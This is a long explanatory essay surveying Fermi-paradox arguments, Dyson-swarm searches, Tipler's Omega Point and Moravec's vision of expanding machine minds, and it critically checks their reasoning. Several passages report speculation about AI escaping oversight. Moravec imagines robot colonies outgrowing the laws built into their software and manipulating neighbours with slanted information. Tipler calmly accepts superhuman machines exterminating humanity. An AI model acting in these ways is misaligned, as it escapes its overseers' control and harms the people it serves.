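In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) uses the lack of any sign of aliens to reason about humanity's own future. He lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, including the first molecules that reproduce, complex cells, sex, animals that use tools, and the stage humans have reached now. Nothing we can see has completed all nine, so at least one of them must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity may have a great future if the hard step is behind us, but we will probably fail too if it is still ahead. Hanson therefore concludes that discovering aliens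 would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the steps up to our own stage are easy.

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet cooling, but we can infer little from this about how hard that step was, because we can only observe a planet on which every step succeeded in time. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so he nearly always fails. In the rare cases where he succeeds, the last three locks take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third.

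Twenty years later, the Oxford researchers Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) questioned whether the silence is surprising in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. In a toy example with nine factors, each guessed to be 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44.

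If we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 percent. A few galaxies with enormous numbers of civilisations keep the average high, while in many others several factors happen to be small.

Using their own estimates of what scientists know, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, before accounting for the lack of evidence of other civilizations. This result depends mostly on their assumption about how often life begins. Their distribution for this rate is so wide that it gives about a 42 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets. Someone who thought chemists had already narrowed the range to a few powers of ten would get a very different answer.

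Taking the silence into account raises the 52 percent to between 53 and 99.6 percent. The low figure uses only the failure to find signals from a thousand nearby stars. The high one uses the fact that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy, so it depends on much the same reasoning as Tipler's. In either case the silence mainly lowers their estimate for the origin of life, the factor they know least about, and hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us and that the silence gives little reason to expect our own extinction.

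*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) begins with a different puzzle, which is why humans seem to have appeared so early. If a planet must get through n hard steps to produce advanced life, the chance that it has done so by time T rises as T^n. With n at six, the paper's middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets are habitable, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today.

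Their explanation is that "loud" civilisations set a deadline for others to appear. Loud civilisations expand fast, last a long time, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. Anyone who finds an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the loud ones arrived. The model has three parameters: the power n, the rate at which loud civilisations appear and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of life on Earth and the rate from today's date, which they treat as a typical time for a loud civilisation to begin. They infer the speed from the fact that we see no loud civilisations. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, one that started a billion light years away and expanded at 90 percent of light speed would reach us only about 110 million years after its first light did, which would leave us little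 time to see it coming.

On these assumptions, loud civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These estimates assume that loud civilisations explain why we are early, so they are not evidence that such civilisations exist. The puzzle of why we are early largely disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life.

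The model also implies that even one other quiet civilisation can ever have existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become loud. If humanity is typical, its own chance of becoming loud would then be just as low.

### Searching for the machines

Astronomers can look for large-scale engineering by searching for the infrared glow of Dyson swarms. A survey that Sandberg and colleagues cite covered 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. A civilisation using a tenth of the starlight could have escaped notice.

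The most promising recent candidates came from Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University. In 2024 it picked out seven red dwarfs from about five million stars within 1,000 light years. All seven show the kind of extra infrared light that a partial swarm would give off, at temperatures of about 100 to 275 degrees above absolute zero. The swarms would have to intercept 7 to 17 percent of their stars' light. Young stars surrounded by dust can look similar, but Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found no sign of youth in the stars whose spectra they studied.

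Images from WISE, the infrared telescope used in the discovery, are too blurry to separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. Radio astronomers had already found sources close to three of the seven stars. This suggested distant galaxies, because red dwarfs seldom emit such strong, steady radio waves. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two of the others. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, less than a fifth of the width of WISE's blur.

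Five candidates still await pictures of this quality. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate that one rare type of dust-shrouded galaxy is common enough to account for all seven candidates by chance. Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search will not have ruled out swarms around the five million stars. Many natural processes produce extra infrared light, so the project can set only weak limits on how common swarms could be, except for swarms that cover most of their star.

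*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without producing anything such surveys could detect. The observations allow this, but such a future would be very different from the one Tipler described. He expected intelligent life to behave like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", and counted the absence of disappearing galaxies as further evidence that we are alone.

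### Must intelligence expand?

Anyone who thinks intelligence is bound to spread through space and rebuild it has to explain why nobody seems to have done so anywhere we can see. One possible explanation, which Tipler gave, is that intelligence is very rare. Sandberg and colleagues show that this requires no strange coincidence. Distance makes the explanation easier to defend, though less so if probes can also travel between galaxies, as *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposed.

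Civilisations might instead fail before they expand. This would have to happen before they launched self-replicating probes, which would go on copying themselves after their makers had died. Ellery includes a hostile superintelligence in a list of possible disasters, but machines that destroyed their makers and then spread through space would be just as visible as their makers would have been. Machines replacing their makers can help explain the silence only if the machines also stay at home or die out.

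Civilisations may also survive but rarely expand. Hart and Tipler dismissed this because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. The strength of their objection depends on how many civilisations there have been. If each has a one in ten chance of expanding, and they decide independently, there is a 35 percent chance that none of ten civilisations will expand. With a thousand, the chance is practically zero. So if intelligence is fairly rare, the lack of evidence of others is compatible with a universe in which most civilisations never want to expand.

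The belief that intelligence must expand is consistent with the lack of evidence for other civilisations only if they are extremely rare or nearly always fail before expanding. Either way, no known example beyond Earth supports it. Hanson relied on the way life on Earth spreads into every place it can use, and nobody yet knows whether life would spread between stars in the same way.

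## Tipler's Omega Point (1986 to 1994)

Tipler also believed that intelligence must spread because life could last forever only by taking control of the entire universe. This argument did not depend on how life behaves on Earth. He told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that the idea began with Dyson's 1979 paper. Dyson had shown how life might survive in an open universe but had given up on a closed one, and Tipler wondered whether life could survive there too.

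Tipler published his answer in 1986, in the article "Cosmological Limits on Computation" and in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, a book written with the astrophysicist John Barrow. The book proposed a "final anthropic principle", according to which intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Eight years later, *The Physics of Immortality* (Tipler, 1994) presented the theory to a general audience, adding over a hundred pages of mathematics and the claim that everyone who has ever died will live again.

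### What counts as living forever

Tipler regards living things as machines that process information, so he defines living forever in terms of bits. Processing must continue until the end of time, and the total number of bits processed must be infinite. He counts only bits whose results could reach a single observer, because the parts of a mind must be able to communicate. The amount of stored information must also grow without limit. A machine with a fixed memory has a fixed number of possible states, so if it runs forever it eventually repeats itself. Tipler calls this the Eternal Return and thinks it would make life pointless.

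Tipler argues that Dyson's scheme fails this test. In a universe at exactly the critical density, there would be too little energy for signals to cross the inhabited region infinitely often. Below the critical density, matter would fly apart too fast to form the ever larger structures that a growing memory needs. The philosopher John Leslie, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in March 1995, doubted that repetition is so terrible. He argued that if a life is good the first time, an exact repeat is just as good and no more boring. Without the demand for a growing memory, Tipler would have had much less reason to prefer a closed universe to Dyson's open one.

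### Steering the collapse

In Tipler's model the universe expands for about 10^18 years before it starts to shrink. Self-replicating probes travelling at close to the speed of light settle a third of it by 10^16 years, three quarters by 10^17 and 90 percent by the time of maximum expansion. They reach the rest early in the contraction. The stars burn out long before then. Sandberg, in *The Tiplerian Scenario*, supposes that the oldest settlements run short of energy and that their inhabitants either move or hibernate until the collapse. If Dyson was right that the last stars go cold after 10^14 years, life would have to survive for about ten thousand times that long before the contraction begins.

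Tipler needed life to survive until the collapse, and he also needed a collapse in which light crosses the whole universe infinitely many times before the end. In a matter-dominated universe that shrinks evenly, light that left one place at the Big Bang reaches the opposite side at maximum expansion and returns only at the moment of final collapse. Near the end, signals no longer have time to cross even short distances, so any two observers eventually lose contact. Event horizons then separate the parts of a civilisation, and finally the parts of a mind.

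The theory takes its name from this kind of collapse. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, had proposed describing the end of time as a set of points. The past of a history that runs to the end is all the events that could have sent it a signal, and two histories end at the same point if they have the same past. Event horizons make these pasts differ, so the end of time consists of many points. If there are no event horizons, every history has the entire universe in its past, and the end of time is a single point, the Omega Point.

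The physicist Charles Misner had worked out in the 1960s how horizons might disappear. The universe would shrink in one direction while staying the same size in the other two, like a ball flattening into a disc. By the time it had shrunk about seventyfold, light travelling in that direction could have circled the universe. The universe would then become rounder again, flatten in another direction and then in the third, and repeat the cycle infinitely many times. Misner had proposed this as a history of the early universe. He dropped it when he realised how improbable the sequence was, since a universe left to itself almost always shrinks in all directions at once.

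Tipler expected life to force the sequence to happen. Barrow had shown that the rates of collapse in different directions are chaotic, which means that tiny changes grow exponentially. The Earth's position in its orbit is also chaotic, and Tipler said that a butterfly flying one metre between flowers could put the Earth on the opposite side of the Sun 500 million years later. He concluded that a civilisation spread throughout the universe could direct the collapse with small pushes. Physicists had already steered chaotic systems into improbable states in the laboratory. Tipler predicted that the universe behaves chaotically at the moments when it has to change direction, but he admitted that nobody knew whether it does.

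Adrian Bowyer objected in a letter to the London Review of Books that predicting a chaotic system requires infinitely precise measurements. This matters less for steering than for prediction, because whoever is steering can keep measuring and correcting. Coordination is a harder problem. When the steering has to begin, light has had time to travel from Earth to the far side of the universe only once, so distant settlements can't have agreed on a plan. Tipler replies that a nearly uniform universe will start to shrink faster in the same direction everywhere, so each settlement will see the same part of the sky growing hot and will push the same way, though he does not explain what they would push with.

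### How an uneven collapse answers Dyson

The uneven collapse also supplies energy. Radiation heats up as space contracts, so if the universe shrinks in one direction, radiation becomes hotter in that direction than in the others. Life could draw energy from this temperature difference. The energy ultimately comes from gravity. In Newton's theory, two point masses falling towards each other release energy without limit as the distance between them goes to zero. Tipler compares the shrinking radius of the universe to that distance.

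In Tipler's calculation, the energy of the uneven motion rises on average as 1/t, where t is the time left before the end. The average temperature rises more slowly, as t^(−1/3). Since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, the number of bits that the available energy could erase rises without limit, as t^(−2/3). This number increases a hundredfold each time the remaining time falls to a thousandth.

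Dyson had found that fitting infinitely many thoughts into the time before a collapse would take infinite energy, with power use rising at least as fast as 1/t², where t is the time left. An evenly collapsing universe can't supply that energy because its radiation is equally hot in every direction. Tipler's answer was an uneven collapse, in which usable energy grows without limit as 1/t and becomes available at a rate proportional to 1/t², as Dyson's formula requires.

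Dyson's formula implies that a society whose temperature rises as 1/t, where t is the time left before the end, has the same number of thoughts each time t halves. It thinks as much between two seconds and one second before the end as between one second and half a second. Because t can halve infinitely often, the formula gives an infinite total. But even starting from 10^18 years, only about 230 halvings fit in before the last 10^−43 seconds, when physicists expect general relativity to fail and have no agreed theory to replace it. Whether the total is infinite depends on what happens in that last interval.

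Tipler accepts that the interval is crucial. He told Horgan that almost all the computation will happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres. He thinks physicists solved the problem of quantum gravity in the 1960s, and that their solution allows him to use classical physics on large scales until the end. Few specialists would agree that the problem is solved.

Nothing made of atoms could survive such a collapse. Tipler expects the heat to destroy molecules by the time the universe has shrunk to between its present size and a thousandth of it. Before then, life must transfer its information to waves that travel round the universe and are contained by the universe itself. The energy of these waves rises as the universe shrinks, so he thinks life might not have to transfer its information again until the last 10^−43 seconds.

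The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature* in 1994, objected that reliable storage and controlled processing would be impossible at temperatures that break up even atomic nuclei. The philosopher Graham Oppy quotes this passage and agrees with it in his critique *Colonising the Galaxies* (c. 1999). Walker (1994), in *Tipler's "Physics of Immortality" Rant / Review*, looked for an explanation of how anyone would compute with free quarks and pure energy and found none. Ellis may have gone too far in calling it impossible, since a computer needs only parts that have distinguishable states and interact in a controllable way. But Tipler had to show that such parts could exist, and he described only where the information would be stored.

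The transfer would also take time, because signals must go round the universe several times while its temperature hardly changes. To slow the collapse, Tipler turned to the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives particles their mass. This led him to predict that the Higgs particle would weigh between 200 and 240 GeV (the unit particle physicists use for mass) and the top quark between 165 and 205 GeV. He also predicted that the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, would be no more than 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec. The top quark weighs about 173 GeV, within his range, but the Higgs weighs about 125 GeV, and astronomers put the Hubble constant near 70. Tipler told Horgan that most of his predictions had been wrong because he had expected the universe to accelerate while contracting rather than while expanding.

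### Raising the dead

If computing power grows without limit, even enormous calculations will eventually take only a small fraction of it. Tipler thinks one of them will bring back everyone who has ever lived. He writes the Bekenstein bound as 3 × 10^43 bits times a system's mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. A person weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere with a radius of one metre, so a perfect description takes at most 3 × 10^45 bits. *From 2100 to the End of Time* gives rounder figures of about 10^45 bytes for a person and 10^123 bytes for the visible universe. A byte is eight bits, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Tipler estimates that a human brain can store at most 10^17 bits, so 10^45 leaves ample room for the exact state of every atom in the body.

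The civilisation would also have to know whom to simulate. Light and particles carry traces of past events, but Tipler concedes that much of this information may be lost in noise. His alternative is to simulate every possible person, which requires no records. If a person can be described in a finite number of bits, the number of possible people is also finite, and they could be in at most about 10^(10^45) different states. The computers could simulate them all, including everyone who ever lived and a far larger number of people who never did. Simulating every possible version of the visible universe would take about 10^(10^123) bits.

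Going through every possibility also gets around the theorem of quantum mechanics that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown state. A machine can still produce one particular state that its builders chose in advance, so Tipler proposes a separate machine for every possible state.

He expects the resurrection to take place between 10^−(10^10) and 10^−(10^123) seconds before the end, and expects that the dead will not notice the wait. This timetable depends on memory growing about as fast as the available energy permits, but Tipler gives a stricter limit in the same chapter. He calculates that a kilogram of anything can process at most 4 × 10^51 bits a second. If the total energy rises as 1/t, where t is the time remaining, the number of bits processed can increase by only a fixed amount each time t halves. The civilisation could still fill a memory of 10^(10^123) bits, but only about 10^−(10^(10^123))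 seconds before the end.

Tipler calls a perfect simulation an emulation, and believes that the emulation of a person is that person. One of his arguments is that people inside an emulated city could never discover that it was not real. Another comes from quantum mechanics, in which two atoms in the same state are indistinguishable, and this has measurable effects. Mixing a cubic metre of oxygen with a cubic metre of a different gas at normal pressure can in principle release enough energy to run a 40-watt bulb for an hour, while mixing it with another cubic metre of oxygen releases none.

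Tipler concluded from this that two human beings in the same quantum state would be the same person. The philosopher Antony Flew had argued that punishing a replica for the sins of the original would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Tipler replied that twins have different memories, and that no court would accept "the copy was only a replica" as a defense for copying a program without paying.

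The oxygen example is not enough to support Tipler's claim, because it concerns duplicates made of the same kinds of particles in the same state. An emulation near the Omega Point would be a pattern of waves that describes a human body, and a description of oxygen would not behave like oxygen if someone mixed it with the gas. Oppy similarly accuses Tipler of confusing things with representations of things, since a simulation of flesh and blood contains no flesh and blood. Oppy also treats it as obvious that the simulation would contain no consciousness, but anyone who accepts substrate independence will reply that the right structure is enough for consciousness, whatever it is made of.

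Walker raises a problem that remains even if emulations are conscious. Suppose a computer several light years away ran a perfect simulation of a living person. The two would not seem to share a consciousness, so it is hard to see why the simulation would continue that person's consciousness if the person had died first. Oppy adds that there could be many duplicates of each of us, probably with no causal connection to our lives. They would all be the original by Tipler's standard, but by a stricter one, the last moments of the universe would contain a vast number of people who wrongly remember being us.

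Tipler also has to explain why anyone would reconstruct the lives of the dead. He thinks the beings of the far future will want to know everything. He also thinks they will have to cooperate to control the universe's collapse, and he uses game theory to argue that they will be loving. Leslie summarises a further motive, that steering a chaotic universe requires immense knowledge of its past, but finds it unconvincing because any practical method would involve something like nudging large asteroids, not reconstructing past lives.

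### From a hypothesis to a law of nature

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler mainly asks what would have to be true if life lasted forever. He writes that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point, because its only support so far is theoretical beauty. But he also proposes, as a law of physics, that a universe exists only if life in it continues into an Omega Point. He argues that to exist is to be perceived, so a universe that loses its observers before the end never exists. Leslie traces this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley and calls it very controversial.

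The proposed law lets Tipler dismiss serious objections. He answers, for example, that it prevents the quantum fluctuations that might wipe out all life near the end. Walker replied that he could just as well make up a law that Christ will return on Easter Day 2001, making the event inevitable.

Tipler later claimed that he could derive the theory from physics that everyone accepts. He published the full argument in 2005 and has given shorter versions to Horgan and in *From 2100 to the End of Time*. The argument begins with Stephen Hawking's discovery that black holes should slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, Tipler says, the information about everything that fell into it would vanish, which quantum mechanics forbids. The universe must therefore end before any black hole has finished evaporating, within about 10^64 years, and it can end only by collapsing. The Bekenstein bound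 implies that a universe collapsing with event horizons could hold less and less information, and eventually none. The second law of thermodynamics forbids such a fall in entropy, so there can be no horizons. But a collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless something guides it, so Tipler concludes that intelligent life must survive to the end to guide it.

Physicists have argued since the 1970s about whether an evaporating black hole destroys information. Many now think the information escapes in the radiation, and Hawking accepted this view in 2004. If they are right, black holes can evaporate completely without breaking any physical law, and the argument gives no reason to expect the universe to end. Nobody has fully worked out how the information would escape, but an unsolved problem about black holes is a weak reason to predict a collapse when the expansion of the universe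 is speeding up.

Tipler's use of the Bekenstein bound also has problems. The bound depends on energy multiplied by size, and in the essay Tipler reasons that it must fall to zero if the energy stays constant while the universe shrinks to nothing. But the energy of radiation rises in inverse proportion to size, so in a universe full of radiation the product does not fall. In the version he gave Horgan, he has to apply the bound separately to the regions between event horizons, where Bekenstein did not guarantee that it holds.

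Tipler uses the second law to rule out any fall in entropy, though physicists usually understand the law as describing what is overwhelmingly probable, and nobody knows whether it applies in the last instants of a collapse. He also uses it to rule out an unguided collapse without horizons, because that would have a probability of zero. Oppy points out, about a similar step elsewhere in the book, that events with zero probability can happen. A dart that hits a board lands on some exact point, although the chance of hitting that point was zero.

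Even if the known laws of physics would contradict one another unless life controlled the universe, there are two possible explanations. Life might be certain to control it, or one of the laws might be wrong or incomplete. The second is much easier to believe, because physicists already know that general relativity and quantum theory do not fit together in the extreme conditions the argument relies on. Tipler's conclusion would also mean that no asteroid or nuclear war could destroy whichever form of life will control the universe.

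Tipler welcomes this implication and writes, "The laws of physics require us to survive". By "us" he means uploads and artificial intelligences. He told Horgan that superhuman machines could exterminate humanity if they wished, but that this did not worry him. The machines would know they could resurrect everyone later, he said, and would regard the extermination as putting people "on ice".

### The reception

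Ellis's review called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He knew the subject well, and Tipler's appendix relies on theorems from a textbook that Ellis wrote with Hawking. Ellis also feared that the book would make life harder for people engaged in serious discussion of science and religion, but Oppy thought they could easily ignore it. Walker, who had admired Tipler's earlier book with Barrow, thought the word "masterpiece" was too generous.

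Leslie was much kinder. He had many doubts about the theory, but the book fascinated him. He considered it a major contribution to the study of the far future that Dyson had begun, and he liked that Tipler based his speculation on actual calculations.

Critics objected to Tipler's religious claims at least as much as to his physics. Tipler identifies the Omega Point with God because he expects life near the end of the universe to be everywhere, control all matter and energy, and know everything that can be known. Oppy replies that a point cannot be a person, and so cannot love anyone or create anything. He adds that the Omega Point is a limit that the universe approaches, not part of space and time. A quantity that grows towards infinity may still be finite at every moment before the end.

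In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, accepted Tipler's ideas about computation but not his theology. He held, as a principle of physics, that it must be possible to build a computer that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps, and an Omega Point seemed the best way for a universe to provide them. Deutsch therefore thought physicists should adopt the Omega Point as their theory of the far future until evidence refuted it. The principle is the weakest part of this argument, since the universe might allow only computers of limited size. Deutsch did not think the beings near the end of the universe would be gods, because they would always have more to learn. Nor could anyone count on them to raise the dead, since their values cannot be predicted.

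Tipler has kept the theology. Horgan dismissed the theory in *The End of Science* as "ironic science", his term for speculation that nobody can test. When Horgan asked Tipler in 2024 why this was wrong, Tipler answered that if the laws of physics are correct, so are all their consequences. This defends the theory only if it follows from those laws. Like Deutsch, Tipler dislikes any utopia that never changes, and he expects that eternity won't be boring because there will be infinitely many things to do.

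## Moravec's expanding cyberspace of machine minds (1988 to 1999)

Moravec expected machines to compete, and thought this would turn the universe into a computer without anyone planning it, whereas Tipler's theory required all intelligent life to cooperate in steering the universe towards its end. Moravec's story starts with machines that clean houses and work in factories.

In the preface to *Robot*, his last book on the subject, Moravec traces the idea to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an article he published while finishing a thesis at Stanford on a robot that could see. In it, he predicted that people and machines would at first settle space together. The people would then become "a parasitic drag", because communities with a higher share of machines would expand faster. The ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and the universe would go to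 a descendant of human culture but not of human genes.

*Mind Children* (1988) brought this to a wider audience. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec imagined a civilisation made from all the life in the solar system, spreading outward from the Sun and "converting nonlife into mind". If it met another such civilisation, the two might merge, needing only a way to translate each other's memories.

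Moravec wrote "Pigs in Cyberspace" in May 1992 for a talk to the American Library Association. Asbahr (1992), in *Hans Moravec's Speech*, posted the text on Usenet that October, and the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* printed it in 1993. According to a message by the reviewer Tom Easton, which Leitl (1997) forwarded in *FYI:psychoceramics*, Bantam planned to publish a sequel to *Mind Children* in early 1994 but cancelled it. Oxford University Press eventually published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which Case (2000) reviewed in *Progress in Robotics*. Moravec had already set out much of the book's view of the far future in essays of 1993 and 1997.

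All these versions depend on machines becoming as intelligent as people, and Moravec estimated when this would happen by studying the eye. In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), he estimated that the retina sends the brain a million signals about ten times a second, and that a robot needs about 100 computer operations to produce each one. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion operations a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 to get ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain.

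In 1978 Moravec expected hardware to match human ability within ten years. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, he admitted to the science fiction writer Charles Platt that his early assumptions had been too optimistic. He now expected robots to do every job better than people by around 2040.

### Where the Exes come from

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected companies run entirely by robots to support all humans, who would receive a pension from birth. Voters would tax the companies heavily and build laws into their software. To keep selling to human customers who already had everything, the companies would have to keep inventing things, and their experiments would become too large and dangerous for Earth.

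They would therefore move their research into space. Sunlight is plentiful there, the vacuum does not harm electronics, and there are no neighbours to endanger. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and use the local material to grow to almost any size.

If their parent companies on Earth went bankrupt, some of these colonies would carry on with nobody to supervise them. The laws in their software would seldom apply so far from people and taxes, and would matter less and less as the colonies redesigned themselves. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

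People could go to space too. Those who stayed on Earth could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted to exceed those limits would have to give up the legal status of a human being, including police protection, a pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space and enough money to set themselves up there. Moravec thought voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy, altered to prefer staying.

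He called these former people and former company divisions Exes. Their origins would soon matter little, since they would constantly trade designs and rebuild themselves. To keep some continuity, each might have a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. Nobody could foresee which principles would work best over very long periods, but through natural selection, Exes with good constitutions would spread while the others died out.

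Moravec also gave the Exes a body, an idea he had begun to develop in *Bush Robots* (1980) because robot hands were so clumsy. A bush robot has a stem that splits repeatedly into smaller branches, ending in microscopic fingers. An example in *Robot Bushes* starts with a stem a metre long. Repeated doubling gives about a billion fingers after 30 branchings, each a thousandth of a millimetre long and able to move a million times a second. After 50 branchings there are 10^15 fingers, each a nanometre long, which is the scale of molecules. Such a robot could take an object apart and rebuild it almost molecule by molecule.

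The bush would need an enormous mind to control its fingers. In principle the smallest fingers could move a billion times a second, so 10^15 of them could make 10^24 movements a second. Even at one computer operation per movement, controlling them all would take a hundred billion times the computing power that Moravec assigned to a human brain. In a caption in *Robot* he gave lower figures of trillions of fingers and a mind a million times as powerful as a human one. He called the bush the "ultimate in physical bodies", though he did not expect bodies of any kind to last.

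### From frontier to cyberspace

The expansion begins with physical robots, which spread much as Tipler's self-replicating probes would. At this stage, the robots that can travel and build fastest compete best.

As the settled region grows, a smaller share of it is frontier. If the robots have settled a sphere and its outermost ten light years count as frontier, the frontier makes up 27 percent of the volume when the sphere's radius is 100 light years, and 0.3 percent when it is 10,000. Nearly every robot is then surrounded by others and can't grow by claiming empty space.

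In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec compares the robots at the edge to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers. An interior robot can grow only by using its own matter better or by getting some of its neighbours' matter. He thinks intelligence is the best way to do both. A robot that understands matter better can force or threaten a neighbour into giving up territory, while one that understands minds better can gradually win a neighbour over by offering it useful but slanted information.

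In Moravec's scenario, limbs and sense organs become a waste of material, so robots turn them into computing elements, which they make smaller and faster. The robots end up as blocks of computronium joined by communication links. Their minds become software that can move between blocks, and "every smallest action is a meaningful computation". Moravec called the result a cyberspace. He told Platt that an outside observer would see a region of space "glowing warmly", with almost nothing visible on a human scale.

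He expected little open warfare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the remains. He also expected many individuals to survive, kept apart by distance, incompatible ways of thinking and deliberate choice. But minds could link up so easily that, as he told Blair, it would be hard to tell an individual from a community.

Moravec's argument depends on his claim that the cleverer mind will "almost always" win a contest, but robots could have other advantages. A robot that controlled most of a star's light could deprive a cleverer neighbour of energy. A robot with good defences might also keep a large part of its matter for purposes other than thought. Competition would still select against waste, but which uses of matter are wasteful depends on which advantages decide the contests.

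In the 1997 essay, Moravec added a last stage in which the cyberspace overtakes the physical robots at the frontier, and the whole becomes a "bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". He did not explain how this would happen. Software could travel at the speed of light and take over robots that had already arrived, but a signal cannot rearrange an asteroid that no machine has reached. The cyberspace could therefore catch up with the frontier, but it would still have to send hardware beyond it.

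### Why faster thought makes space feel larger

If everything in the cyberspace ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice no change in their surroundings, because their own thoughts would speed up by the same amount. But messages can't travel faster than light, so the inhabitants would do more thinking while a message was on its way. Distant places would seem to move further apart in subjective time.

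Moravec gives the example of a mind that lives through a year in one second. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a message from Earth to the Moon would take more than a year of that mind's subjective time. A message to the Sun would take about 500 subjective years, and one to the nearest star about 130 million.

Denser storage has a similar effect, since it puts more inhabitants and data between any two points. Moravec compared this to the old steady-state theory of the universe, in which new hydrogen atoms appear everywhere just fast enough to keep the universe's density constant as it expands. His cyberspace would keep growing for its inhabitants even if its outer edge stopped moving.

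The same delay limits the size of a fast mind. If the parts of a human brain need to coordinate within about a tenth of a second, the corresponding parts of a mind running 30 million times faster have about three billionths of a second, in which light travels only about a metre. Moravec imagined a person's mind spread over many distant locations, but such a mind would have to think slowly or let its parts think separately. A bubble many light years across could therefore be a single mind only if that mind were extremely slow. It would be better described as a huge number of small minds that rarely communicated with one another.

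### How many people would fit

In "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec estimated how many people the cyberspace could hold. He assumed that engineers would never approach the Bekenstein bound and would need 100 atoms to store each bit. He estimated that a human mind would take less than 10^15 bits, and that a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much.

| Step in the estimate | Amount |
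|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10^56 |
| Bits they can store, at 100 atoms per bit | 10^54 |
| Bits for one person with body and surroundings | 10^18 |
| Bits for a city of a million people | 10^24 |
| Cities in one solar system | 10^30 |
| Cities in a galaxy of 10^11 stars | 10^41 |
| Cities in a visible universe of 10^11 galaxies | 10^52 |

Moravec printed the last figure as 10^51, which is ten times too small. The error doesn't affect his point, because he expected later inventions to raise the total much further. One solar system could already hold far more cities than the 10^22 stars he estimated were in the visible universe.

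Nearly all the atoms in this estimate are in the Sun, which has more than 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass. To use them, the machines would have to take apart the star that supplies their energy. If they used only the planets and smaller bodies, they would have less than 0.2 percent of Moravec's 10^56 atoms, or about 10^53, enough for about 10^27 cities.

The estimate also covers only storing minds, and running them would take energy. If the 10^36 inhabitants of Moravec's solar system shared all the Sun's present output equally, each would get less than a billionth of a watt, while a living human brain uses about 20 watts. The number that could run at once would depend on how efficiently their computers used energy, which Moravec did not calculate.

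By 1997 he was using the Bekenstein bound itself. He had also changed his figure for a hydrogen atom from a megabyte to a million bits, which is much closer to what the formula gives. He suggested that a computer could store more than one bit per atom by converting an atom's mass into many low-energy photons, each storing one bit. An atom yields more photons if each has less energy, but lower-energy photons take up more room, take longer to read and survive only at lower temperatures.

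At the limit set by the bound, the matter in one human body could hold 10^45 bits, enough for a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. Moravec did not say how anyone would build such a store.

### Earning a living as a program

Moravec expected the inhabitants of the cyberspace to need memory and computing time to survive, and to earn them in something like a free market. Some would convert undeveloped matter, as builders do. Others would sell inventions, or programs that customers could add to their own minds. Agents would find business for others, banks would lend computing time, and artists would sell their work at unpredictable prices. An inhabitant that could not cover its costs would shrink until it disappeared or merged with another. He thought corporations were the closest present-day comparison.

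An uploaded human mind would do badly in this market. Moravec pointed out that people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an upload would need at least the illusion of a body. A chess program doesn't need one, because it works directly with positions and moves and has no representation of wooden pieces or its opponent's face. Moravec described its consciousness as "pure chess", though few people would agree that a chess program is conscious.

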